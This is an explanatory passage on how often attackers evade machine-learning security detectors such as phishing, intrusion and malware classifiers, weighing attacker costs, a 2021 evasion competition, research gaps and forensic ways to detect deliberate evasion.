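Attackers may prefer simple methods because they require fewer resources. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, argues that calculating an adversarial example takes far less than building a tool that produces many different attacks with no obvious feature in common. He also asks why a defender should prioritize adversarial examples when many attacks of more common kinds already get past detection.

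A 2021 competition to evade phishing detectors shows why costs are hard to measure. Contestants had to alter ten phishing pages so that they looked the same but got past seven detectors. Four teams succeeded completely:

| Final place | Queries | What is known about the effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 320 | Two people, who finished on day 42 |
| 2nd | 343 | Not described |
| 3rd | 608 | One person, who finished on day 12 |
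| 4th | 9,982 | Probably automated, with little human work |

The winners' attack used the fewest queries, but they took far longer than the team in third place. Their actual effort was less than the 42 days suggest, because they deliberately waited to see how the others did. Still, the query counts that papers usually report leave out skilled people's time, the most expensive resource. In a review of 88 papers on adversarial machine learning from leading security conferences, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues found only three that gave a cost in money, and none that counted human effort. Only a fifth of the papers tested a real system.

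More recent work has added little field evidence. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade intrusion detection, but it cites an earlier paper by Apruzzese and colleagues for this and does not investigate the question anew.

### The case for taking evasion seriously

The lack of known cases is weak evidence that evasion is rare, because even common evasion could go unnoticed. A classifier that labels an attack benign raises no alert, and an organisation may delete the flow record long before it discovers the intrusion by other means. Even if investigators still have the traffic, they may attribute the miss to a weak detector rather than to deliberate evasion.

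Whether real attackers calculate gradients may also matter little if other methods work. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* treats simple, blind changes to traffic as the most practical attack, since they require neither queries nor knowledge of the model. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attacker who tries random changes and keeps the best one, which is much the same strategy as a gradient-based attack but doesn't require calculating a gradient.

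It is less clear how well random changes work on network traffic. Random edits always fooled Mathews and colleagues' fragile DNS detector, but random delays hid only a small share of the flood traffic in Han and colleagues' test. A guided search did considerably better in that test, so skill still gave the attacker an advantage.

Evasion also has advantages that a comparison of costs can miss. Schneier on Security's *Attacking Machine Learning Systems* (2023) points out that feeding a model misleading inputs uses the system as it was designed to be used, which is much safer for the attacker than breaking into the computer that runs it. Such attacks could also scale better than hacking computers one at a time. This fits Berlin's point about tools, because a tool that is expensive to build costs little per victim if it works against every customer of the same product.

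Defenders therefore have a reason to test against stronger attackers than they currently see. They cannot rely on a detector's design staying secret, and an attack that is too expensive today may become cheaper. But they can't work out from a worst-case test how much to spend on the problem. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues recommend weighing the cost of each defence against the likelihood of the attack. They also see value in defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common.

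Better records would help settle how common evasion is. After discovering an intrusion, an organisation that keeps its packet captures could run the traffic through its detector again and compare it with the attack tool's default output. Unexplained padding or delays that lowered the detector's score would suggest deliberate evasion but not prove it. In a 2023 poster on their study, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues call for research on such forensic work and concede that real attackers may compute gradients.
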